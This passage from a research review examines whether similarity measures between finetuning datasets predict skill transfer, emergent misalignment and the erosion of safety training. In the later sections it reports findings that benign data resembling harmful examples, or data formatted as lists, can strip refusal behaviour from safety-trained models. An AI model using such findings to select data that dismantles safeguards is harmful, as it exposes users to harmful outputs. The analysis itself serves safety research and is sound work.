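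Protection aims to overwrite what A taught, so it works best when feature similarity is high and readout similarity is low, the combination that is worst for preserving a model's skills. Corrections of A's own medical answers have this combination, and they worked better than ordinary chat in Epifano's experiment.

Readout similarity can also depend on how the labels are coded. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) notes that sorting handwritten digits into odd and even, and then into those up to 4 and those above 4, can use the same features with different readouts. If one output means "odd" in the first task and "above 4" in the second, the tasks agree on six of the ten digits. If that output instead means "up to 4" in the second task, they agree on only four, so the sign of the average interaction could flip even though the digits and categories are the same. Finetuning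 datasets for one language model avoid this ambiguity because they share a vocabulary.

### Gradient conflicts in language models

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared the gradients from different wordings of the same training tasks. On Llama-3.2-1B, the average cosine between wordings was 0.543, and the lowest for any pair was 0.294. But on 57.2% of the weights, at least two wordings gave gradients of opposite sign. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained with LoRA, the average cosine was 0.549, and signs conflicted on 63% of the trainable weights.

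These results are compatible because the inner product sums the contributions of all the weights. The gradients (5, 1) and (5, −1) conflict on one weight out of two, but their inner product is 24, so a small step on either lowers the loss on both. The share of weights in conflict also depends on how many gradients are compared. With five wordings and random signs, about 94% of weights would have at least one disagreement, so 57.2% is not especially high. Sign conflicts on many weights are therefore poor evidence that one dataset will counteract another.

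Averaging the gradients from the different wordings reduced their length by 19.7%. This adds little to the cosine result, since five gradients of equal length with an average cosine of 0.543 would lose about 20% anyway. The conflicts on individual weights still seem to affect what the model learns. For each weight, Sadrieh averaged only the gradients that agreed with the majority sign, which roughly halved the variation between wordings in the two small, fully finetuned models. It gave no such advantage in the larger models trained with LoRA.

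Different tasks can also have similar gradients, at least in supervised finetuning. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, then compared the resulting weight changes (task vectors). With supervised finetuning, the cosines ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 1 in absolute value, and some pairs, such as mathematics and code, pointed in opposite directions. With reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely, the cosines averaged only about 0.00001.

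Their explanation is that supervised gradients share a large component, which reinforcement learning removes. In their method, the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages add up to zero. Suppose a good answer to a mathematics question has the gradient (5, 1, 0) and a bad one has (5, −1, 0), while the good and bad answers to a coding question have (5, 0, 1) and (5, 0, −1). Supervised finetuning on the good answers gives gradients with a cosine of 25/26, or 0.96. With advantages of 1 and −1, reinforcement learning subtracts the bad answer's gradient from the good one's and divides by two, which leaves (0, 1, 0) for mathematics and (0, 0, 1) for code. These are at right angles.

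Zhu and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the interference. The supervised bound depends on the full length of the gradients, while the reinforcement learning bound depends only on how much the gradients vary between answers to the same question. Both bounds limit the size of the inner product but don't determine its sign.

Because of the shared component, the gradients of two supervised datasets may have a positive cosine even if the datasets teach conflicting lessons, so zero is the wrong baseline for forecasts. The first-order filler formula subtracts $g_B$ from $g_F$, which removes whatever B and the filler have in common. Its forecast therefore depends on whether B is more or less aligned with malicious answers than the filler is.

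Even so, similar weight changes didn't lead to good transfer in these experiments. Supervised finetuning on the four tasks in sequence left performance 23.1% below the original model's on average, while finetuning on the mixed data raised it by 7.4%. Transfer between tasks could also be one-way, which cosine similarity can't predict because it is the same in both directions. Finetuning on science reduced logic accuracy from 31.0% to 10.0%, while finetuning on logic raised science accuracy by 1.1 points, within the reported error.

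Adding finished task vectors gives mixed results as well. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, finetuned GPT-Neo 1.3B on several language-understanding tasks. Adding two task vectors worked well when they were nearly at right angles, as the paper's theory predicts, but also when they were correlated. But Zhu and colleagues found that adding the supervised task vectors for their four reasoning tasks kept only 65.4% of the performance of the separate models, compared with 94.2% for reinforcement learning. A high cosine between task vectors may mean that the tasks share something useful, or that adding the vectors will move the weights too far in a shared direction.

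### From one step to a training run

In *Boosting Multi-Domain Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models through Evolving Interactions between Samples*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used gradients to estimate how training on one example affects the loss on another. They found that these effects change as the model learns and aren't fixed by what the examples mean. Their method, EVIC, therefore repeats the estimate during training, each time selecting examples that help the dataset as a whole. On a mixture of code, mathematics and general tasks, it did better than all the baselines they tested.

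The factorisation suggests why this happens. Suppose A and its correction both teach the model to write short medical answers. At the start, this shared lesson contributes +0.5 to their inner product and their contradictory advice contributes −0.2. The total is +0.3, so the datasets appear to help each other. Once the model has learned the format, its formatting errors shrink and the shared lesson contributes only, say, +0.02. The total is then −0.18, so a measurement at the starting weights would have given the wrong sign. A short warm-up reduces this risk, and Sridharan and colleagues trained on 5% of the data before measuring gradients.

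Changing errors also explain how chat can counteract A even if training on chat alone barely changes the model. Suppose the original model gives a probability of 0.98 to a kind reply to some chat prompt and 0.02 to a malicious one. The error is 0.02 on each reply, so training on the kind reply barely moves the weights. If training on A then lowers the kind reply's probability to 0.70, the error becomes 0.30, and the chat gradient becomes 15 times as long if the representation is unchanged. Training on chat now counteracts A, but only where A has changed the answers to chat-like prompts. This fits the finding by Dubiński and colleagues that misalignment survived on prompts resembling the harmful code.

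This suggests measuring $g_B$, $g_F$ and $g_M$ after a short run on A. The forecast would then depend on A, and it would take one short run for each harmful dataset instead of one for every pair. These first-order estimates could replace many training runs, but only after they have been tested against the results of real ones.

In theory, a first-order approximation can remain accurate for a whole finetuning run. Sun and Raskutti proved that a finetuned network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights, with an approximation error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the network's width. When this holds, the similarities between examples stay nearly constant and only the network's errors on those examples change. But the proof covers very wide networks with small learning rates and a single numerical output, and nobody has shown that the runs that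 cause emergent misalignment meet these conditions.

Interference may also depend on model size. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, pretrained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks, and the larger models had less gradient interference between tasks. In their simpler regression model, interference falls because a larger network can learn the common tasks more completely, so the gradients of those tasks become weak and no longer overwrite what the network has learned from rare ones. Gradients from a small substitute model may therefore overstate the conflict in the larger model that a team plans to finetune.

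The optimiser can also reverse the sign of the interaction. The first-order rule assumes plain gradient steps, but AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. Suppose the gradient is (4, −1, −1) on A and (1, 1, 1) on B. Their inner product is 2, so a plain gradient step on A lowers the loss on B. AdamW's first step uses only the signs of A's gradient, (1, −1, −1), whose inner product with B's gradient is −1, so it raises the loss on B. Taking the inner product of B's gradient with the optimiser's actual update, instead of with A's raw gradient, would correct this. Sadrieh's cosines come from raw gradients, so they may not match the steps taken in training.

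Finally, a lower loss on M doesn't guarantee more malicious behaviour, because training on almost any fluent text could make the answers in M more likely. One remedy is to pair each malicious answer in M with a kind answer to the same question, matched for length and style, and replace $g_M$ with the difference between the two gradients. This cancels much of what the answers share. The result would predict whether training makes malicious answers more likely relative to kind ones, but the misalignment rate depends on the answers the model actually generates, which may not include either answer in a pair.

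## Checking similarity against measured transfer between skills

These predictors are simpler to test on ordinary skills than on malice. Accuracy is easier to score, and a single study can cover hundreds of mixtures. The results also include real conflicts, because training on one skill can make a model worse at another.

### Measuring transfer within a mixture

*A Helps B While B Hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) used 751 finetuning runs to measure how eight kinds of exercise affect one another. The runs covered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion. GPT-5-mini wrote all the exercises from the same 110 papers on motor control, so the datasets differ mainly in what they ask. Four kinds have short, fixed answers: fill-in-the-blank, term matching, and multiple choice with one or several correct options. The other four ask for definitions,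 causal explanations, critiques of a study's methods, or answers to "multi-hop" questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence.

Every run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the kinds of exercise in the mixture (the sources). The mixture left out the target, which is the kind of exercise used to test the model afterwards. For each target $T$, Siboni and Rostami fitted an additive model:

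$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S \in M} \beta_{S \to T}$$

Here $y_T(M)$ is the accuracy on the target after training on the set of sources $M$, $\mu_T$ is a constant, and $\beta_{S \to T}$ is the change in accuracy from adding source $S$. In an invented example, $\mu_T$ is 27% and the coefficients are +5 points for definitions, +1 for fill-in-the-blank and −9 for critiques. The predicted accuracy is 33% for a mixture of definitions and fill-in-the-blank, and 24% after critiques are added.

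Because the total stays at 6,000, adding critiques also cuts the other two sources from 3,000 examples each to 2,000, so the −9 includes the effect of diluting them. To allow for this, Siboni and Rostami subtract the average coefficient, here −1, which leaves +6, +2 and −8. Each number is the expected change from replacing an average source, which isn't itself neutral, with the one in question. The transfer map is the full set of these numbers for every source and target.

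The additive model assumes that sources don't interact, which was the main weakness of scoring each dataset separately. For these skills, the assumption makes predictions only a little worse. On held-out Qwen3-32B mixtures, the additive model explained 77% of the variation in accuracy within each target, and adding a term for every pair of sources raised this to 84%. The number of sources alone explained 11%.

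### One-way transfer and interference

On Qwen3-32B, replacing an average source with definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points, while replacing one with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. Without subtracting the average coefficient, the second effect was −1.9 points. The two directions clearly had opposite signs in only three of the 28 pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral, but the effects clearly differed in size in about half of the pairs.

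The correlation between the effects in the two directions was 0.304 on Qwen3-32B, so even the best symmetric score could account for only (1 + 0.304)/2, or about 65%, of the variation in the map. Some of the remaining 35% is estimation noise, but the clear one-way pairs show that some of it is real asymmetry.

Critiques had the largest negative effect, lowering multi-hop accuracy by 9.7 points on Qwen3-32B and by almost as much on Mistral. Siboni and Rostami call a target's most harmful source its interferer. Training Qwen3-32B on equal parts of all seven sources gave 22% multi-hop accuracy, barely above the 20% it reached without finetuning. It is unknown why critiques lower multi-hop accuracy. Answer length doesn't seem to explain it, since critiques average 37 words, multi-hop answers 35 and the helpful definitions 32.

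### Forecasts recorded before training

Siboni and Rostami choose a mixture for a target by keeping every source whose original coefficient is positive. The predicted gain over training on all seven sources is minus the sum of the dropped coefficients. They recorded their predictions before training the mixtures that would test them, and trained each mixture with three seeds.

Across eight combinations of model, corpus and target, the forecasts had an average error of 2.31 points. The average error would have been 6.20 points if every forecast had been zero, and 4.80 if every forecast had been the best single number chosen with hindsight. On Qwen3-32B, the selected mixture raised multi-hop accuracy from 22% to 34%, a gain of 11.9 points compared with the forecast 9.9. The forecast had the wrong sign in two cases, both for causal explanations, but neither loss was distinguishable from zero.

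The test had only eight cases, and most of the predicted gain on multi-hop questions and critiques came from dropping the interfering source, so it mainly shows that the map can find one harmful source. A second test used the Qwen3-32B map to choose mixtures for the four smaller Qwen3 models. The chosen mixture beat training on everything in 11 of 12 cases, and the average prediction error was 2.28 points, compared with 4.64 for predicting no effect.

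### Choosing sources by embedding similarity

Siboni and Rostami also tested selecting sources by similarity. They averaged the text embeddings of sample question-and-answer pairs from each source and kept the sources whose averages were closest to the target's. This method compares centroids, but of text embeddings rather than hidden states. It kept the same number of sources as the map did.

The table gives the gain, in points, over training on all seven sources. The similarity figures come from subtracting published margins between single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

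| Model and target | Chosen by similarity | Chosen by map | Did similarity keep the interferer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, causal explanations | +1.7 | +1.2 | No |
| Qwen3-32B, multi-hop | +10.1 | +13.2 | No |
| Qwen3-32B, critiques | +0.5 | +8.6 | Yes |
| Mistral, causal explanations | +0.8 | +2.2 | Yes |
| Mistral, multi-hop | +7.6 | +17.2 | No |
| Mistral, critiques | +0.3 | +7.8 | Yes |
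| Qwen3-32B on a second corpus, causal explanations | −1.9 | 0.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B on a second corpus, multi-hop | +0.5 | +2.5 | No |

Selecting sources by similarity beat training on all of them in seven of the eight cases. In four cases, though, the selection included the interfering source, and the gain was at most 0.8 points. The two large gains, both on multi-hop questions, depended on how many sources were selected. With five, the selection included critiques, and the gains shrank to 0.3 points on Qwen3-32B and 1.3 on Mistral.

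On Mistral, the similarity mixture for multi-hop questions left out critiques, which interfered, but it also left out definitions, the most helpful source, and scored 9.7 points below the map's mixture. Mixtures chosen by ranking sources on how well each did when trained alone scored within 2.8 points of the map's mixtures in all six cases from the first corpus. That ranking used measured effects on the target, which embeddings don't provide.

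### How far the transfer map can be trusted

A written answer counted as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of a reference answer from GPT-5-mini, so answer format could affect the scores. On critiques, 94% of the answers from the Mistral model trained on all seven sources had more than one sentence, compared with 0.2% from the model trained on the selected mixture. The 8.6-point gain on critiques disappeared when only single-sentence answers were compared, although the model trained on all seven sources gave few of these. The two largest gains, both on multi-hop questions, were almost unchanged under the same check.

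Dropping sources also increases the number of examples from each remaining source, from about 857 with seven sources to 1,500 with four. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more training on helpful sources rather than from the absence of a harmful one. Replacing the dropped source with neutral text would separate the two explanations, but no run kept the number of examples per source fixed.

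The map didn't carry over well to a second corpus, made from 951 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy. On Qwen3-32B, the two corpora's maps correlated at 0.55, though critiques were again the worst source for multi-hop questions. The second corpus had smaller training pools and about a tenth as many test items, so noise may explain part of the difference. The Qwen3-32B and Mistral maps for the first corpus correlated at 0.88. Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is a property of the data, shared across models.

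Other experiments suggest that this isn't always true. In *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted Python exercises into ten categories by the kind of computation in the solution, then finetuned six models on each category. On medium-difficulty mathematics problems, general implementation exercises raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 7.6 points, while exercises in dynamic programming (building a solution from those of smaller problems) lowered it by 2.9. On Llama-3.2-3B, implementation exercises lowered accuracy by 1.9 points and dynamic programming raised it by 1.9. Yu and colleagues averaged three seeds but ran no significance tests, so the smaller effects could be noise. Their results are still a reason to check a map before using it on another model family.

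The additive model also ignores training order. In a separate experiment, Siboni and Rostami trained Qwen3-4B on definitions and critiques in two blocks. Multi-hop accuracy was 9.6 points higher when definitions came last than when critiques did, and 7.8 points higher than when the same examples were shuffled together. They had predicted that putting the more helpful source last would improve results by half the difference between the two sources' effects. This held for only one of the five pairs they had chosen as tests. Three gave unclear results, and one went the other way by 5.5 points.

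### Subject matter and hidden statistics

People often choose finetuning data by subject, assuming that training on mathematics data helps with mathematics tasks and training on reviews helps with review tasks. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik et al., 2025) tested this by finetuning Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time, with 10,000 examples each, and measuring each resulting model's accuracy on ten tests.

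| Finetuning data | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | School mathematics problems | 9.8% | 19.2% |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | School mathematics problems | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Mathematics word problems | Code | 21.6% | 20.5% |
| Toxicity labels | Sentiment of Flipkart product reviews | 63.6% | 83.9% |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | Sentiment of Flipkart product reviews | 63.6% | 40.0% |

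Finetuning on code improved school mathematics more than finetuning on arithmetic did, while finetuning on mathematics slightly harmed code. Training on toxicity labels helped the model judge product reviews, but training on another set of product reviews made it much worse at this. Still, many of the gains were between datasets on the same subject. Among the three sentiment datasets, finetuning on one improved accuracy on another in four of six cases, by up to 26 points, and finetuning on word problems raised accuracy on school mathematics to 45%.

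Krishna and colleagues attribute many of the exceptions to statistical features of the datasets. The code answers were closer in length to the school mathematics answers than the arithmetic answers were, and a finetuned model tends to carry its new answer length over to other tasks. The balance of labels also mattered. Raising the share of negative Flipkart reviews from about 20% to 50% reduced the finetuned model's accuracy on film reviews from 77.2% to 57.8%. Negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer, so the model may have learned to treat long reviews as negative. Comparing the datasets' subjects wouldn't reveal this change, and even comparing their centroids wouldn't show that length had become a misleading cue.

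Krishna and colleagues also searched for broader traits by applying principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation, to the table of scores. Four components explained about 75% of the variance. Based on which tests scored highly together, they interpreted these components as reasoning, sentiment, language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers. These labels are tentative, because with only ten models and ten tests, four components would explain a large share of the variance even in random scores.

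The similarity between finished task vectors didn't predict which skills would transfer either. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.5-4B on 15 roles from nine word and grid games. Task vectors were more alike for two roles in the same game than for roles in different games. For one pair of roles, whose task vectors had a cosine of 0.13, finetuning on each role raised the score on the other, by 10.0 and 6.9 points. For the two roles in the guessing game Taboo, with a cosine of 0.07, it lowered the score on the other by 13.3 and 12.5 points. Both cosines were well above those of the other pairs they compared, which were about 0.02. Each role had only about 20 test games, so the scores are noisy and give weak evidence about any one pair.

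### Overlap between the components that tasks use

Two tasks can also be similar in that they rely on the same parts of the network. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, finetuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on six datasets. There were two datasets each for classifying sentiment, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

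For each finetuned model, they estimated the importance of every connection between components such as attention heads and feed-forward layers. They masked the words that mattered for the task, measured how much the signal along each connection changed, and multiplied that change by the slope of the task score with respect to the signal. The overlap between two tasks is the fraction of their 400 most important connections that the tasks share.

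When two datasets were for the same kind of task, finetuning on one improved performance on the other in 23 of 24 comparisons (six ordered pairs on each of four models). Performance generally fell across the 24 ordered pairs of different tasks, and Li and colleagues report that greater overlap went with greater damage on every model. Their figures for individual pairs support this most clearly on Qwen2-0.5B, where they give a correlation of about 0.55. On Llama-2-7B, the figures seem to show the opposite. The four pairs with the greatest overlap (39% to 47%) lost less than 5% of their performance, while the pair with the least overlap (3.5%) lost 88%.

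Overlap doesn't determine whether transfer will help. On Qwen2-0.5B, the sentiment datasets Yelp and SST-2 had an overlap of 33.5%, and finetuning on Yelp improved performance on SST-2 by 24%. Yelp's overlap with the question-answering dataset SQuAD was almost the same, at 33.75%, but finetuning on SQuAD reduced performance on Yelp by 58%. Knowing whether the tasks required the same kind of answer would have predicted the direction of both effects.

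Li and colleagues then tested whether the shared components were responsible for the damage. They froze the components that two tasks had in common, finetuned the rest of the model on one task, and tested it on the other. In all nine combinations of model and task pair, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary finetuning, by 2% to 84%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed the training.

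However, freezing any important part of a model limits how much finetuning can change it. A run that froze an equal number of unshared components would show whether the overlap itself matters, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't report how well the partly frozen models learned the first task. If they learned less of it, some of the protection could come from weaker training.

### Interference between tasks that agree

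Training on one task can interfere with another even when their answers are consistent, as in the linear models of forgetting. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small models on seven geometry tasks about 5,075 real cities. The training data contained only code numbers for the cities and answers to questions such as the distance or compass direction between two cities, so a model had to infer the map to answer well. Park then took a model trained on all seven tasks and finetuned it on questions about Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Every answer came from the same coordinates, so learning about Atlantis through one task should in principle help with the others.

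Similarity did partly predict when this happened. Park trained a separate model on each task and compared their representations with centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle}{\lVert K \rVert \, \lVert L \rVert}$$

The centred matrices $K$ and $L$ contain the similarity between every pair of cities in the first and second model, respectively. CKA is the cosine between the two matrices. If both models represent Paris close to Lyon and far from Lima, CKA can be high even if one model's layout is rotated relative to the other's. Pairs of tasks with higher CKA tended to show more transfer when the seven-task model learned about Atlantis through only one of them.

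Park also finetuned the seven-task model on all 21 pairs of tasks. The expected improvement on each test was the better of the results from the two tasks alone:

$$\text{Imp}_i(D_j \cup D_k) = \max\left(\text{Imp}_i(D_j),\, \text{Imp}_i(D_k)\right)$$

For example, if angle questions alone gave an improvement of 0.8 on some test and perimeter questions alone gave 0.5, their mixture should give 0.8. Mixtures that included the distance task fell short of the better task's improvement, and all the mixtures that fell far short included it. Each task kept its full 100,000 examples in the mixture, so the shortfall wasn't caused by having fewer examples from the better task.

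The distance task also had unusually low CKA with the others. After training on task pairs that included it, a linear readout of Atlantis cities' coordinates made errors nearly ten times as large as after training on other task pairs. Park suggests that the distance task leads the model to store new cities in parts of the representation that the other tasks don't use. The model placed Atlantis cities correctly when they were part of pretraining from the start, so their unusual location didn't cause the large errors.

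Low similarity was associated with interference here, whereas overlap was associated with damage in the comparison of translation, sentiment and question answering on Qwen2-0.5B. These findings are compatible because the tasks are related in different ways. Park's tasks all depend on the same coordinates, so a shared representation lets one task benefit from another. Sentiment classification and translation share components but require different outputs, like the tasks that harmed each other in Hiratani's linear model.

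Only the distance task stood out as divergent, so the link between low CKA and harm rests largely on one task in a small artificial setting. A wider model with about four times as many parameters showed the same problem. Park describes the findings as correlational and doesn't claim that raising CKA would prevent the harm. The CKA values also came from models trained from scratch on each task, and training a large model that way to compare finetuning datasets would be far too expensive.

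### Forecasting which examples a model will forget

Similarity can also be learned from past interference. *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) studies what happens when a few training steps correct one wrong answer. In one case, the training corrected an answer that FLAN-T5, an instruction-following model, gave to a question about research methods. The model then stopped recognising "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates, although nothing in the text of the two examples suggests that one should affect the other.

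Before the correction, the model scored "duplicates" at −2.23 and "not" at −2.30 on the weight-loss example, so "duplicates" narrowly won. The correction lowered both tokens' scores by more than 3 on the research question, where neither had any chance of being the answer. About a tenth of this change carried over to the weight-loss example, lowering "duplicates" to −2.63 and "not" to −2.56, which was enough to reverse the answer. An example with a wider margin would have kept its answer after the same change, so a forecast based only on text similarity would miss part of the cause.

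Jin and Ren trained an encoder to predict such failures. It turns each example, including its answer, into a vector $h$, and the forecast is

$$P(j \text{ forgotten after learning } i) = \sigma(h_i \cdot h_j + b_j)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability. The term $b_j$ reflects how often example $j$ was forgotten after earlier corrections. If this happened after 5 of 100 corrections, $b_j$ is log(5/95), or −2.94. An inner product of 0 then gives a probability of 5%, and an inner product of 2 raises it to 28%. Unlike an ordinary embedding model, this encoder learns from records of forgetting, so two examples get a large inner product if learning one tends to break the other, whether or not they have similar meanings.

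This method gave better forecasts than a simpler model of how score changes carry over from one example to another. The simpler model worked fairly well on the language model BART but failed on T5 models. Replaying the examples that the encoder predicted the language model would forget also reduced forgetting more than replaying random ones. But the encoder requires a record of earlier corrections and their side effects, and it forecasts the effect of a single example. To forecast the effects of whole datasets in the same way, a team would first need measured results from a range of mixtures.

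## Testing whether similarity predicts the loss of safety training

Models also learn from examples to refuse harmful requests, and later finetuning can undo this even when the later data is harmless. Here, dataset A is the safety training data and dataset B is the later finetuning data. Counteraction is interference in this case because developers want the model to keep refusing. It might be predicted by B's similarity to harmful data or by B's similarity to the safety data itself.

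### Benign data that resembles harmful data

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested the first kind. They finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, on sets of 100 benign examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two general instruction datasets. They chose some sets at random and built others from the examples closest to a few harmful ones. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of 520 harmful requests that the model fully answered, averaged over five seeds.

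| 100 benign examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Closest in representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Closest in gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |

The rate was 0% before finetuning and 65.8% after it on 100 openly harmful examples. Similarity was therefore a good predictor on these two datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the representation ranking was reversed. The closest examples gave a rate of 18.3%, and the most distant gave 47.3%. Gradient similarity to harmful answers alone also failed, with 4.9% for the closest Dolly examples and 47.9% for the most distant. The gradient results in the table use a comparison that also includes safe answers to the same harmful questions.

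The sign of the gradient cosine was also a poor predictor. Random Alpaca examples had an average gradient cosine of about −0.04 with the harmful data, so finetuning on them should have made harmful answers slightly less likely, but it raised the attack success rate from 0% to 13%.

Format explains part of the effect. Many of the closest examples were lists, and when He and colleagues rewrote the answers in the random Alpaca sets as lists, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that safety training depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, so finetuning a model to open with "1." may make it less likely to open with a refusal. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) also reports that answer structure affects how much safety survives finetuning, but describes it as only one factor.

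### Similarity to the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested the second kind of similarity in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They could not vary the safety data of a finished chat model, so they built their own by finetuning the Llama-2-7B base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples. The safety examples paired harmful prompts with Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses.

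For each later finetuning task, Hsiung and colleagues ranked 7,774 safety examples by their average cosine similarity to the task's data, using the hidden state at the last token of each answer. They then trained separate models on the most similar examples, the least similar examples, or a random selection, and finetuned each model on the task. The four tasks were 100 list questions from Alpaca, 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, 52,000 Alpaca examples, and SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.

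The harmfulness score is the percentage of unsafe answers to a benchmark of harmful requests, as judged by a moderation model.

| Safety examples | Before later finetuning | Lists | Harmful answers | Alpaca | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.33 | 79.00 | 75.33 | 55.33 | 55.67 |
| All 7,774 | 3.33 | 69.67 | 64.00 | 32.33 | 29.67 |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.00 | 74.33 | 67.00 | 44.67 | 39.00 |
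| 5,000 random | 6.67 | 72.67 | 66.67 | 41.33 | 36.67 |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.67 | 71.67 | 69.67 | 39.67 | 35.67 |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.67 | 78.33 | 76.67 | 48.33 | 55.00 |
| 1,000 random | 21.67 | 77.00 | 76.33 | 56.33 | 48.67 |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.33 | 76.67 | 76.33 | 45.33 | 47.67 |

With 5,000 safety examples, the Alpaca scores follow the predicted order, and the gap between the most and least similar subsets is 5 points. The scores move in steps of a third of a point, which suggests that the test has about 300 requests and that the gap is about 15 answers. The order reverses on the harmful answers, where the most similar subset scores 67.00% and the least similar scores 69.67%. With 1,000 safety examples, the random subset does worst on Alpaca, slightly worse than the model with no safety data. Across the eight comparisons in the table, the most similar subset averages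 2.6 points worse than the least similar.

The number of safety examples mattered more than their similarity. Training on all 7,774 gave a lower score than training on the 5,000 least similar ones on every task, by 5.3 points on average. A developer who had removed the most similar examples to make the safety training last would have ended up with a less safe model. (The two subsets of 5,000 must share at least 2,226 examples, so the comparison between them understates any effect of similarity.)

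### Where the gap of 10.33 points comes from

Hsiung and colleagues report that low similarity reduces harmfulness by up to 10.33 points, but no pair of scores in the table above differs by that much. The figure matches the difference in two other results. In one, they added safety examples equal to 3% of the Alpaca data during the later finetuning, and the scores were 27.67% for the 5,000 most similar examples and 17.33% for the least similar. In the other, they finetuned the larger Llama-2-13B on SAMSum, and the corresponding scores were 80.33% and 70.00%.

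This gap is the largest on the benign tasks for the two Llama-2 models. Other gaps are larger, including 11.7 points for Llama-2-13B on the harmful answers and 20 points for Gemma-2-2B on SAMSum. Adding safety examples back also had a bigger effect than choosing them by similarity, lowering the Alpaca score by 17 points for the model trained on the 5,000 most similar examples.

The direction of the similarity effect is much more consistent than its size. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Gemma-2 models, and a revised version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* adds Qwen3-0.6B. Across the five models, the most similar subset did worse than the least similar in 35 of 36 comparisons when the later finetuning included no extra safety examples.

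However, some of these models differed before the later finetuning began. The next table gives the score for the 5,000 most similar examples minus the score for the 5,000 least similar, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Gap before later finetuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.8 | 3.9 |

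On Llama-2-13B and both Gemma models, most or all of the final gap could therefore come from weaker safety training at the start. This comparison is rough because scores tend to bunch together as they approach 100%. The pattern is less clear with 1,000 safety examples, where the gap grew from 2.0 to 13.1 points on Gemma-2-2B but shrank from 7.0 to 2.8 on Gemma-2-9B.

One possible reason for the gap at the start is that the safety answers most similar to ordinary finetuning data are those in which Llama-2-7B-Chat helped instead of refusing. A subset with fewer refusals would teach refusal less well, regardless of any later finetuning. Counting the refusals in each subset would test this.

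### Competing explanations

Hsiung and colleagues think that safety training on a narrow set of examples overfits, so finetuning on similar data easily breaks it. The revised paper cites as evidence that similarity scores vary less within the most similar subsets than within the least similar ones. But the least similar subsets may therefore be more varied, and varied safety examples could teach refusal more robustly even if their similarity to the later data had no effect. Separating the effects of variety and similarity would require subsets that are equally varied but differ in average similarity.

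A preliminary experiment has a related problem, in that it doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of list format. Finetuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a single cluster of similar Alpaca examples gave a harmfulness score of 56.33%, compared with 40.67% for the examples that He and colleagues' method ranked as most harmful. For Dolly, the scores were 68.67% and 52.33%. The revised paper concludes that similarity within the finetuning data, rather than the list format alone, causes the loss of safety. But the Alpaca cluster consists of list questions, and the sample answers from the Dolly cluster are also lists, such as the names of four oceans. A cluster of similar examples in ordinary prose would be a better test.

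Hiratani's linear model suggests a mechanism that doesn't involve narrowness. Safety examples teach the model to refuse, while most later finetuning teaches it to comply. If the two datasets have similar representations, training on the second overwrites more of what the model learned from the first. The overwriting should be greatest for the harmful answers, which contradict the safety data most directly. But on Llama-2-7B, the gap on that task was −2.7 points with 5,000 safety examples and 0.3 with 1,000. On Llama-2-13B, it was 4.3 and 11.7 points, respectively, so the results are inconclusive.

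The tables have no error bars or repeated seeds, so random variation between training runs could explain the irregular scores. In He and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation across seeds was 8.6 points for random Alpaca examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with five seeds, and after four passes through the data the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A single gap of 5 points is therefore weak evidence. But seed noise is unlikely to explain why 35 of 36 comparisons went the same way, so the subsets probably do differ systematically, whether in similarity, variety or the number of refusals.

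### Should protective data resemble the threat?

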